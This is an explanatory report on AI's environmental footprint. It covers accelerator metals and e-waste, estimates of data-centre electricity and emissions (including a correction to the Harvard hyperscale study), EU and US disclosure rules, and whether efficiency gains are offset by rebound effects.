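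The flat trend for metals is almost entirely a product of the model. For a card with an 8-square-centimetre processor and 80 gigabytes of memory, the model gives 196 kilograms of CO2e, of which memory contributes 147. The metal result is 6.06 grams of antimony equivalent, but 6.05 grams of that is a constant the model assigns to the board, casing and heat sink of every card. A newer card could contain much more copper without changing the result. The study therefore provides useful evidence on carbon but little on whether cards now need more metal.

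The supply of a metal can be at risk even when plenty remains in the ground. Most cobalt, which some data centres need for backup batteries, comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Gallium, used in some semiconductors, is mainly a by-product of processing aluminium ore, so producers can't easily supply more of it without processing more ore. A mine closure or an export ban could cause a shortage of either metal.

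### What recyclers recover

Electronic waste, or e-waste, is discarded electrical and electronic equipment, from refrigerators to servers. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) cites a world total of 62 million tonnes in 2022, of which 22.3% was documented as collected and recycled. If recyclers extracted 90% of a metal from that documented share, they would recover only about 20% of the metal in all the waste. Informal workers recycle some of the remainder, which often exposes them to lead, cadmium and mercury.

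Servers should be easier to collect than household gadgets because a relatively small number of companies each own many of them. *E-Waste-Bench* provides labelled photographs for training software to sort used data-centre hardware by type and condition, so that working parts can go to new owners. Its terms forbid using it to recover data from storage devices. The risk of such recovery gives companies a reason to destroy old drives.

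### How much hardware AI will discard

In 2024, Wang and colleagues projected that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of e-waste from 2020 to 2030, depending on how fast server capacity grew. World e-waste over the same eleven years should come to roughly 760 million tonnes, so generative AI's share would be 0.2% to 0.7%.

The projection also gives a rough idea of AI's share of copper demand. If copper made up a fifth of the 5 million tonnes, the discarded hardware would contain about 90,000 tonnes a year, or 0.4% of the 23 million tonnes the world mines each year. Newly bought hardware would contain more because the fleet is growing, and power lines and transformers would add to the total. The share could be much larger for a metal produced in small quantities, such as gallium.

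Aczel and colleagues give a much higher rate, up to 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030, without citing a source. At that rate, a single year would produce half of Wang and colleagues' highest total for eleven years, and 3% of the 82 million tonnes of e-waste projected worldwide for 2030.

The figure of 2.5 million tonnes is best treated as an extreme scenario. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight accelerators, weighs about 130 kilograms, so 2.5 million tonnes would be about 19 million such servers. If each had drawn 7.92 kilowatts, as the Brookhaven server did, together they would have used about 1,330 TWh a year. The IEA projects about 950 TWh for all the world's data centres in 2030, including the newer machines still in service. Racks, batteries and cooling equipment add weight, but even if they doubled the weight per server, the discarded machines would have used about 670 TWh a year.

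### How long accelerators stay in use

Waste projections depend heavily on how long hardware lasts. A fleet kept at a million servers discards about 333,000 a year if each lasts three years, and about 167,000 if each lasts six.

There is little evidence on how long accelerators actually last, and many studies assume a number. *Tucano 2 Cool* assumes three years, while Morrison, Na and colleagues assume four. Some of the energy measurements published in 2026 come from NVIDIA's A100, introduced in 2020, and T4, introduced in 2018. These examples show that some chips remain useful for six to eight years, but not how many do. An accelerator can also leave one company's data centre and work for years in another, so it may become waste long after it is first retired.

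Projections with a fixed end date can exaggerate how much waste is avoided by using servers longer. Suppose that purchases double every year. If servers last three years, the waste by 2030 includes everything bought up to 2027. If they last four years, it includes only purchases up to 2026, so the projection shows about half as much waste, even though owners will discard the servers bought in 2027 a year later. Longer use reduces waste permanently only if companies buy fewer new machines because of it.

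Keeping a server in use longer can also raise emissions. In the earlier example, replacing an H100 server in Poland with a more efficient one saved enough electricity to offset the carbon from manufacturing in about 54 days. Those savings don't recover any copper or tantalum, so replacing the server early cuts carbon but uses more metal than keeping it running or finding it another user.

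## How large the total is and how well it is known

The UN University's projections of carbon, water and land use all start from an estimate of data centres' electricity use, which nobody has metered worldwide. Published totals also cover different things, because "AI's electricity use" can mean the electricity used by all data centres, by data centres built for AI, or by AI computing wherever it runs.

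### Three totals

The IEA puts the electricity use of all data centres, including those that store email, process payments and stream films, at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that the world's total electricity demand grew by 3%.

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which are designed to hold large numbers of accelerators, rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Together, these increases would bring it to 4.5 times its 2024 level. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) similarly states that it will more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030.

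Much AI computing, meaning training and inference, runs in ordinary data centres, and AI-focused sites can also do other work, such as scientific simulation. The electricity used by AI-focused sites could therefore be more or less than the total used for AI. According to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, most statistical systems don't record AI data centres separately.

The growth rates limit how large the AI-focused total can be. Electricity use by all data centres grew by 17% to 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of about 70 TWh. If AI-focused sites grew by 50%, a third of their 2025 use was new. Even if they accounted for all 70 TWh of the increase, they used only about 210 TWh, or 44% of the total. The figure could be higher only if other data centres used less electricity than in 2024.

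Some researchers use estimates for all data centres as estimates for AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) describes an economic model of AI's effect on the climate. The model's starting value for the AI sector's emissions, in about 2020, comes from estimates for all data centres. These range from 38 to 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on the system boundary and on whether they include embodied emissions. The starting value is 220 million tonnes, which is more than the IEA's figures imply for the electricity of all data centres today, and AI was a small part of data centres' work in 2020. This value is probably several times too high, though the model may still be right about the direction of the effect.

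### Where the estimates come from

The most direct way to estimate the energy use of AI computing from outside is to multiply the number of accelerator servers that manufacturers have shipped by the power each draws and the hours it runs. Shipment figures don't show where the servers went, as *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* points out, so the analyst has to guess the carbon intensity of their electricity.

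Xiao and colleagues used limits on chip supply to project that AI servers in the United States would emit 24 to 44 million tonnes a year between 2024 and 2030. A widely shared headline equated this with the emissions of 24 million cars, which The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?* calls a misreading. The headline writer seems to have mistaken tonnes for cars. An average American car emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, so the projection equals the emissions of roughly 5 to 10 million cars.

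Another method starts from a list of data centres. The analyst finds the electrical capacity of each one and multiplies it by a load factor, the average share of that capacity in use. A study summarised by Altiorem, a library of research on sustainable finance, did this for about 2,800 American data centres with a load factor of 55%. This method shows where the electricity is used but seldom what the computers are doing with it.

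Company reports are based on actual electricity bills. Structure Research (2026) used reports from 33 data-centre providers and nine large cloud companies to estimate that consumption rose from 199 TWh in 2020 to 362 TWh in 2025. The 2025 figure is a quarter below the IEA's, probably because many businesses and governments run their own data centres and don't report on them separately.

Company reports are also hard to add up. Computing's *Built at any cost* notes that much of Oracle's equipment sits in data centres run by its rivals, which makes its scope 2 emissions look low. Oracle overwrites its past emissions data every year, so outsiders can't follow the trend. Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* found that owners' public figures don't always cover the largest source of a data centre's emissions.

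Utilities meter every data centre they supply, so grid data could in principle show how much electricity data centres use, but the published figures are often for power rather than energy. According to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), the grid power supplied to American data centres, including those that mine cryptocurrency, rose by 25% in 2025 to 64.4 gigawatts. If they drew that much power all year, they would use 564 TWh, more than the IEA's total for data centres worldwide, so the 64.4 gigawatts must be closer to a peak or a capacity than to average use. At a load factor of 55%, annual use would be about 310 TWh.

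Another approach is to multiply the energy per answer by the number of answers. A service that handles 2.5 billion prompts a day at Google's median of 0.24 Wh uses 0.22 TWh a year, or about 0.05% of the electricity used by all data centres. The IEA calculates that if a simple AI text query replaced every web search, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. Short text answers therefore don't explain the growth in demand. Training, video, reasoning and agents must account for much more of it. But the IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI, so nobody outside the companies can make the same calculation for these services.

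### The IEA's projections and their rivals

The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the agency's figures for total electricity use as 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres' share would rise from 1.7% to 2.8%, which the IEA rounds to 3%. They would account for about 9% of the growth in global electricity demand from 2025 to 2030.

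The projection has barely changed since the IEA's *Energy and AI* report of April 2025, which gave 945 TWh, and growth in 2025 was in line with what the agency had expected. Both are some evidence for the projection, but the two reports come from the same organisation and probably use much the same model. The IEA released *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) on 19 November, so the April figures are no longer its most recent outlook.

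Other estimates of current use are fairly close to the IEA's. The UN University's total for 2025, as reported by Bisnow, is 448 TWh, 8% below the IEA's. Estimates for 2030 differ much more. The IEA's 2025 report included three alternatives to its central projection, the Base Case. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) describes what each assumes, and *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) gives approximate growth rates for data-centre capacity. The last column of the table applies those rates to the 485 TWh used in 2025, assuming that electricity use grows in step with capacity.

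| Case | What it assumes | Growth per year | Use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | Slow adoption of AI, weaker investment | 3% | 560 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services as the Base Case, less energy for each | 6% | 650 |
| Base | Continued growth | 14% | 950 |
| Lift-Off | Stronger adoption, faster construction | 21% | 1,260 |

Growth in 2025 fell between the Base and Lift-Off cases, but the IEA thinks rapid growth before 2030 has become less likely because chips, grid connections and gas turbines are in short supply. A shortage of the fast memory used in accelerators should last until at least the end of 2027. The agency sees a higher path as more likely after 2030. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* reports an upper limit of about 4.4% of the world's electricity in 2035.

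Forecasts for the United States vary even more. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) takes Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's projections, which stop in 2028, and extends their low and high growth rates of 13% and 27% a year to 2030. Applied to the IEA's estimate of about 200 TWh for American data centres in 2024, these rates give about 420 and 840 TWh in 2030. The higher figure would leave only 110 TWh of the IEA's world total for the rest of the world, so it and the IEA's forecast can't both be right.

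The IEA projects that data centres will emit around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. The agency describes this as a doubling, which implies roughly 175 million tonnes now. Dividing that by 485 TWh of electricity use gives 361 grams per kilowatt-hour, below the world average of 435, as expected given how many data centres are in the United States and Europe. The UN University's higher figure, 399 million tonnes of CO2e in 2030, is based on a world average carbon intensity.

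### The Harvard inventory

In November 2026, *Nature Sustainability* published the most detailed study so far of a large group of data centres. Researchers at Harvard University estimated the electricity use and emissions of 403 "hyperscale" sites in the United States from May 2024 to April 2025. Hyperscale sites are very large facilities that serve cloud and internet companies. The full method is in a June preprint by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*.

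No public list of such sites exists, so the researchers bought one with 675 entries from Baxtel, a company that tracks data centres. They converted each address to a point on a roof and matched the point with a building outline from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. Then they examined aerial and satellite images for the usual signs of a hyperscale site, such as several large buildings of the same size with electrical equipment beside them. They kept the 403 sites whose floor area they could establish.

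Baxtel's data included the electrical capacity of 397 of these sites. For the other six, the researchers trained a model to predict capacity from floor area, climate and the local grid. The model is not very accurate, but leaving out those six lowers the totals by only about 1%.

The average site had a capacity of 39.9 megawatts, including cooling. The researchers multiplied capacity by the hours in a year and by a load factor:

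403 sites × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 = 82 TWh

This is about 1.8% of American electricity use. Kobie (2026), in *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark*, reports that the country has around 5,000 data centres. By that count, the 403 sites would be 8% of the total, but they used about 40% of the electricity that the IEA attributes to all American data centres.

The load factor is the weakest input, because the researchers could not observe how hard any building was running. They therefore calculated four scenarios.

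| Load factor | Reasoning | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Ordinary servers, in a building sized for their rated power | 68 |
| 0.58 | Ordinary servers, in a building sized for their measured peak | 82 |
| 0.663 | Average load of the servers, applied to the whole building | 93 |
| 0.70 | More of the sites train AI models | 99 |

Guidi and colleagues support their central choice of 0.58 with a separate calculation from typical PUEs in each climate, which gives 0.59. The result depends on how much spare capacity they assume and whether they start from the servers' rated or measured power. The other three combinations give 0.64, 0.66 and 0.71. Guidi and colleagues reject the two that start from rated power because these would count some of the spare capacity twice. Even so, 0.64 would raise the total to about 90 TWh, so the true figure seems more likely to be above the central estimate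 than below it.

To calculate emissions, the researchers assigned each site to the local organisation that balances supply and demand on the grid. They assumed that every power station in that area supplied the site in proportion to its annual output. Under this method, called location-based accounting, fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, nuclear power 21% and renewables 25%. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, found that technology companies in North America got 68% of their electricity from renewable sources, according to Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use*. Most of that gap probably comes from contracts and certificates for renewable power, although the two groups of companies are not the same.

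Virginia had 142 of the sites and used about 21 TWh, a quarter of the total. Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa together used more than half.

The published central estimate is 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a range of 21 to 31 million. EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) compares this with Denmark's 25.57 million tonnes in 2024, and notes that the comparison excludes other greenhouse gases. WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Francesca Dominici, the study's senior author, comparing the total with Michigan's emissions. Her comparison holds only for electricity use. Michigan uses about 100 TWh a year, close to the study's upper estimate, but emits well over 100 million tonnes.

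Kobie writes that hyperscale data centres emit three times as much as "previously estimated", but the earlier estimate, 10.5 million tonnes, was for 2018. Most of the difference probably reflects seven years of growth rather than a correction. The article also gives the electricity use in terawatts instead of terawatt-hours.

### Why the emissions figure halved

An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, reported emissions of more than 52 million tonnes for the same 403 sites in the same twelve months, twice the published figure. It also reported that the sites' electricity had a carbon intensity 52% above the American average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour, or about 561 grams. The published totals instead imply 314 grams, which is below the average.

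| Version | Electricity (TWh) | Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 93.7 | 561 | 52 |
| Lower load factor | 81.8 | 562 | 46.0 |
| Newer grid data (June 2026 preprint) | 81.8 | 545 | 44.6 |
| Published article | 82 | 314 | 25.7 |

The preprint explains the two smaller changes. Lowering the load factor from 0.663 to 0.58 cut the estimate by about 6 million tonnes, and replacing 2022 grid data with 2023 data cut it by another 1.4 million. The estimate fell by the remaining 19 million tonnes between June and November, while the electricity use and the mix of fuels stayed the same.

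The likely cause is a choice between two of the emission rates that the US Environmental Protection Agency publishes for each area. The total-output rate divides emissions by all the electricity generated there. The combustion rate divides the same emissions by only the electricity from power stations that burn fuel, so nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power don't lower it. The June preprint labels its figures for three large areas "combustion CI" (carbon intensity). EconoTimes reports that the published article compares its 314 grams with a "total-output" average of 348.

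The preprint's own numbers for PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, point to the same explanation. Coal supplied 13.8% of PJM's electricity and gas 45.5%. At 960 grams for coal and 400 for gas, the rates of two units in Shi and Yan's model of that grid, the average over all electricity is:

0.138 × 960 + 0.455 × 400 = 314 g per kWh

Fossil fuels supplied 60% of the electricity, so the average for fossil-fuel plants alone is about 524 grams. The preprint gives 535 grams. Shi and Yan put PJM's actual average at 350 to 360 grams.

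If this explanation is right, the preprint multiplied all the data centres' electricity by a rate that applies to little more than half of it, then compared the result with a national average that covered every kind of power station. Fossil fuels supply about 60% of American electricity, so the matching national rate would have been around 580 grams, and the data centres' 545 would have been below it. The correction also explains why the share of the data centres' electricity used in areas dirtier than the national average fell from 90% in the preprint to about a quarter in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026). It moves PJM, which alone accounts for 46% of the electricity, from above the average to below it.

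The published figure is therefore the one to use, although the older ones are still in circulation. Wood Mackenzie's *Decarbonising data centres* puts the carbon intensity of American data centres at 548 grams, "48% above the grid average". Both numbers are almost the same as the preprint's. A company that used them for its own sites could overstate its emissions by about three quarters.

The corrected figure is still an average share of the grid's emissions. Guidi and colleagues say that anyone deciding where to build should use consequential methods instead. Shi and Yan's marginal rates for PJM are about twice the published average. The study may also miss gas plants that data centres run on their own land, because the government data mainly cover plants that supply the grid. It also doesn't separate AI from other computing.

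Outsiders can check the calculation but not the list of buildings, because the researchers' agreement with the data provider forbids them to release it. Dominici writes that "our code is public, so anyone can check our work", and a careful reader of the code could have found the problem with the emission rates.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market then have until August 2027. The European Commission can enforce it from August 2026.

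This documentation is not public. Developers have to give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to tell business customers the energy figure. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. The Act is also unclear on whether a model's energy consumption includes inference, which matters most for popular models.

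Under a separate EU scheme, the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, or about 60 servers like the one at Brookhaven, must report to a European database every year. Operators report, among other things, their electricity and water use, the share of renewable energy and the waste heat they reuse. The Commission therefore receives much of the information that the Harvard researchers had to model. The public sees only combined figures for each country and for the EU, because the rules keep figures for individual sites confidential. Operators also don't have to report how much of the electricity went to AI.

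Data center operators in the United States rarely have to disclose where their sites are or how much power they use, as Dominici found when she looked for a list of sites. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that would have made many large listed companies report scope 1 and 2 emissions that matter to investors. It suspended the rule during court challenges and stopped defending it in March 2025.

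California has gone further with SB 253, which requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion a year to publish their scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 from 2027. The large AI and cloud companies pass that threshold, but many of them already published such totals voluntarily. A total for a whole company also doesn't show how much energy one data centre or one model uses.

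The newest commitment is the voluntary Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, which Turkey and the ITU launched on 16 November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate talks. According to WGAU, it calls for countries and companies to run data centres on clean power, use energy and water efficiently, reuse or recycle hardware, and be more open about electricity, water and emissions. At the launch, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, rejected a common defence of the industry, saying, "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now".

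A pledge can't compel a company that prefers secrecy, and what the signatories publish matters more than who signs. Publishing each site's metered annual electricity use would remove the range of 68 to 99 TWh in the Harvard study. Estimating AI's share would also require data on the electricity used by accelerators and the machines that support them. Companies have both kinds of data for their own operations, but even Google, which published its median electricity use for a text prompt, has not disclosed how much electricity all its AI services use.

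## Whether efficiency lowers the total

Although the energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, by the IEA's estimate, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. A simple identity connects the two figures:

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

If each task used a tenth of the energy it had used the year before and total energy use still rose by half, people must have run 15 times as many tasks (1.5 ÷ 0.1). The IEA also reports that the major model providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier, so the average user would have run five times as many tasks.

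That calculation assumes the tasks stayed the same, but people have also moved to video, reasoning and agents, which take far more energy than a short text answer. Suppose a service answers 1,000 simple questions in its first year, using one unit of energy for each. In the second year, a question takes 0.1 units and an agent's task takes 100. The service would use 1,500 units to handle 3,000 questions and 12 agent tasks. The number of tasks would have roughly tripled instead of rising 15-fold, and the agent tasks would account for 80% of the energy. An analyst therefore has to apply the identity to each kind of task separately, then add the energy used for training.

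### Rebound and backfire

The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that disappears because cheaper use leads to more use. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, expresses it as a percentage:

rebound = (1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving) × 100

Suppose a chatbot uses 100 GWh a year and a better model halves the energy per answer. The expected saving is 50 GWh. If the lower cost leads people to ask for 40% more answers, the chatbot uses 70 GWh, the actual saving is 30 GWh and the rebound is 40%. If people ask for three times as many answers as before, the chatbot uses 150 GWh and the rebound is 200%. Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, because the efficiency gain increased the total.

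Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, distinguish between direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound. Direct rebound occurs when people use more of a product because it has become cheaper. Indirect rebound occurs when they spend the savings on something else that uses energy, as when the owner of an efficient car puts the money saved on fuel toward a flight. Economy-wide rebound includes both, as well as broader changes such as the growth of new industries.

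Direct rebound can begin inside a laboratory. *Efficiency is Not Enough* (Wright, Igel and colleagues, 2023) describes a researcher whose improved model trains on one GPU instead of two, in half the time. Each run now takes a quarter of the GPU-hours, so the researcher is tempted to test more settings. If the GPUs draw the same power as before, doing more than four times as many runs uses more energy than the original plan.

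### Jevons's argument about coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons rejected the idea that using fuel economically reduces consumption. "The very contrary is the truth," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024). More efficient engines made steam power cheaper, so people used it for more purposes and coal consumption rose.

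For the same to happen with computing, demand must respond strongly to price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Jevons's result requires an elasticity above one (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). The table shows the effect of a tenfold fall in both energy and price per task for a service that initially uses 100 GWh. The fall in price multiplies the number of tasks by 10 to the power of the elasticity.

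| Elasticity | Growth in tasks | New total (GWh) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 32 | 24% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 100 | 100% |
| 1.18 | 15-fold | 150 | 156% |

The last row matches the IEA's figures, so lower prices could explain all the growth in 2025 if the elasticity were 1.18, the tasks had stayed the same and prices had fallen as fast as the energy per task. Prices may not fall that fast, because electricity is only part of the cost of an answer. If the energy per task fell tenfold but the price only fivefold, the elasticity would have to be 1.43 just to keep total energy use level.

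Demirer and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft or Amazon, estimated elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They compared companies that offer the same open model at different prices. A company that cut its price by 1% sold about 1.1% more tokens, but it took some of the extra sales from competitors. The elasticity of the whole market must be lower, so the researchers doubt that Jevons's argument holds in the short run. They don't rule it out in the long run, because companies may take years to learn how to use a cheaper technology. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also found that demand responds weakly to price overall, although use of some very cheap models rose sharply.

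Efficiency can also raise energy use without increasing the number of tokens. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, because they moved to more capable models as these appeared. If the better models also use more energy per token, much of the energy saving is lost.

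### Growth that would have happened anyway

Luccioni and colleagues give NVIDIA's sales as an example of direct rebound. The company shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips had become more efficient. But sales would probably have risen anyway, since AI was gaining new users and capabilities. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls rebound one of the "most empirically supported" mechanisms behind AI's environmental risks, but a rising total doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise.

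In the chatbot example, suppose that the number of answers would have doubled anyway, but the lower cost tripled it instead. Without the better model, the chatbot would have used 200 GWh. The expected saving was therefore 100 GWh, but the actual saving was 50 GWh, a rebound of 50%. Efficiency lowered the total compared with what it would have been, even though the total rose from 100 to 150 GWh.

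A sudden price cut can help separate the two causes if similar products keep their old price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes such a case from the summer of 2026, when the marketplace sold two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, at half price for 19 days. OpenAI also cut its own prices during that time, which brought the total discounts to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 11% for Sol, a model with no discount.

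This may not be backfire, because about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies' models. Their combined share rose 11-fold, from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens. Since neither model's use grew more than 13.8-fold, total use of the marketplace grew by at most about a quarter. Some of that growth had nothing to do with price. The models were less than three weeks old when the discount began, and in the six days after it ended, their daily use was 38% higher than during it.

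Price cuts are also an unreliable sign of efficiency. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered Luna's list price by roughly 80% as pressure from cheaper Chinese models grew. OpenAI said software improvements had cut the cost of serving its models by 20% (quoted in Willison (2026)). Competition or other savings must explain the rest of the price cut. According to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), companies with spare capacity have sold tokens below cost to win customers. Such subsidies can raise energy use without any gain in efficiency, and the extra use may end when prices rise again.

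To study whole economies, researchers use long statistical series. Santetti modelled American energy use, economic activity and oil prices together, and looked for unexpected drops in energy use that the other two didn't explain. He treated these drops as efficiency gains and found that almost all the savings vanished within about three years. Other estimates he cites for the United States put the share of savings lost at anywhere from 13% to 104%, so the method matters greatly. None of these estimates is specific to AI. A company could learn more by lowering the price of a model for a random group of customers, then comparing the energy used by all their AI activity with that of other customers.

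### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade, if everyone in machine learning adopted four practices.

| Practice | Reduction | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Model: choose a more efficient design | 5–10-fold | Computation |
| Machine: use chips made for machine learning | 2–5-fold | Energy per computation |
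| Mechanisation: use efficient cloud data centres | 1.4–2-fold | Building overhead |
| Map: choose a location with clean electricity | 5–10-fold | Carbon per kilowatt-hour |

Multiplying the highest values gives their headline figures, a 100-fold cut in energy and a 1,000-fold cut in carbon. In their worked example, training Primer, a 2021 model, on Google's newest chips took 83 times less energy and emitted 747 times less carbon than training the original Transformer to the same quality on a 2017 GPU in an average data centre.

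Two of these practices offer savings that a developer can make only once. A data centre with a PUE of 1.1 could save just 9% more by eliminating all its overhead, and Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, report that the largest operators have been stuck near that level. Likewise, a developer already on the cleanest grid can't cut emissions further by moving. Most of the industry is still far from that point. Google trained GLaM in Oklahoma on electricity it rated at 88 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the Harvard inventory gives an average of 314 for large American data centres. Some developers have moved to dirtier electricity, such as xAI, which reportedly powers its Colossus supercomputer mainly with gas turbines.

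Models and chips have continued to become more efficient, but developers have used much of the gain to train larger models. By the estimate given earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations uses about 80 times as much electricity as GPT-3's did, despite better hardware.

The forecast also relied on Google's own record, which showed machine learning's share of the company's energy use holding steady from 2019 to 2021. But a constant share of a growing total also grows, and Google's electricity use has kept rising, by 37% in 2025 alone. Patterson and colleagues suggested that budgets would encourage restraint, since "everything has a budget". Those budgets have since grown, and the IEA puts capital spending by the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75% in 2026.

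Another premise was that the world's data centres had kept their energy use almost level. From 2010 to 2018, the amount of computing rose by 550% and energy use by only 6%, so energy per unit of computing fell by 84%. But in 2025, data centres' electricity use grew by 17%.

Training emissions have shown no sign of a plateau so far, and the rapid growth at Google, which adopted the four practices, is strong evidence against the forecast. The forecast could still come true by the end of the decade, however, and nobody publishes the world's total emissions from training. Its defenders can also argue that the industry never fully adopted the practices.

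### The case against relying on efficiency

Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024), in *How Green Can AI Be?*, tested the forecast against a database of notable AI models. They had enough information to estimate the training energy of about 200 models, and found that it had risen exponentially from 2012 to 2024. Then they recalculated the emissions as if the carbon intensity of electricity had fallen by 25% a year from 2019. Emissions per model still rose, even though carbon intensity would have been about three quarters lower by 2024.

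The study shows that cleaner electricity at that rate would not have offset the growth of leading models. It is weaker evidence about the whole field, because the database over-represents models that advanced the state of the art and the researchers didn't add up every training run. They reasonably describe the trend as consistent with rebound, but competition and investment could also have produced it.

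Wright and colleagues point out that a method that saves energy at one stage of a model's life may use more at another. For example, a developer has to train a large model before making a small one that imitates it. Running a model more efficiently also does nothing about the mining and manufacturing needed to produce the hardware.

According to Wiesner and colleagues, reasoning models have removed a limit on demand for computing. Earlier growth slowed once most people had the services they wanted, since a person can watch only so many films. Reasoning models can give better answers the longer they work, so developers can use any efficiency saving to run more computation. But a better answer has to be worth its price, and Demirer and colleagues found that even in late 2025 most use went to models well below the most capable ones, especially for tasks such as translation. Demand for reasoning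 may therefore level off for simple tasks while continuing to grow for programming and research.

One reply from those who are less worried is that efficiency frees capacity, so the same data centre can serve more people. This is a benefit, but it doesn't lower total electricity use while customers are waiting for that capacity. If every accelerator is busy, electricity use depends on the number of accelerators, and a more efficient model only gets more work out of them. The total falls only if companies respond by building less.

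Another reply is that prices and shortages will limit growth, as the IEA expects until 2030. The agency adds that data-centre investment now depends on outside lenders and investors, who could lose confidence. But companies are spending heavily to remove the physical shortages, which may not limit growth for long.

Data centres use only a few per cent of the world's electricity, so even backfire in AI would have a limited effect on the world total. But that doesn't show that efficiency will reduce AI's own electricity use.

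The IEA's High Efficiency case for 2030 is about 300 TWh below its central projection, but it assumes demand for services stays the same. If rebound cancelled 60% of that saving, about 120 TWh would remain.

### Limiting use itself

Sufficiency means limiting how much people use a resource, whereas efficiency means getting more from each unit. In AI, a sufficiency measure might be a smaller model, a shorter answer, or a decision not to use AI for a task.

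In the AI Energy Score tests, switching OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from its high reasoning setting to its low one cut the energy per answer by 80%, but some answers will be worse at the low setting. If the high setting always solved a problem and the user could retry the low one until it worked, the low setting would save energy as long as it succeeded more than one time in five. The user would also spend time checking the failures, and that time can easily be worth more than the electricity.

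Sometimes a smaller model performs just as well. Paz-Ruza, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *A robust methodology for long-term sustainability evaluation of Machine Learning models*, retrained models for tasks such as classification and recommendation each time their data grew by 50%. Some models' emissions rose steeply over repeated retraining while their performance barely improved. The experiments used small models on one computer, so they don't show how often this happens with large language models.

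France's standards body, AFNOR, published a voluntary specification for "frugal AI" in 2024. It separates frugality from efficiency by having developers first show that a task needs AI and that a less demanding method wouldn't do. A Spanish specification, UNE 0086:2025, instead sets out how to measure a system's energy use and emissions, including those from making the hardware. Measurement can reveal waste, but a developer can follow the Spanish specification and still build an unnecessary AI system.

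Voluntary restraint can also lead to rebound. When accelerators are scarce and one customer uses less, more capacity is left for another. Wiesner and colleagues therefore propose binding caps on the energy available to data centres, or "compute budgets" for people and institutions. A cap that governments enforce rules out backfire by definition. Luccioni and colleagues note that Ireland and the Netherlands have already restricted new data centres in some regions. However, a company refused permission there can build in another country.

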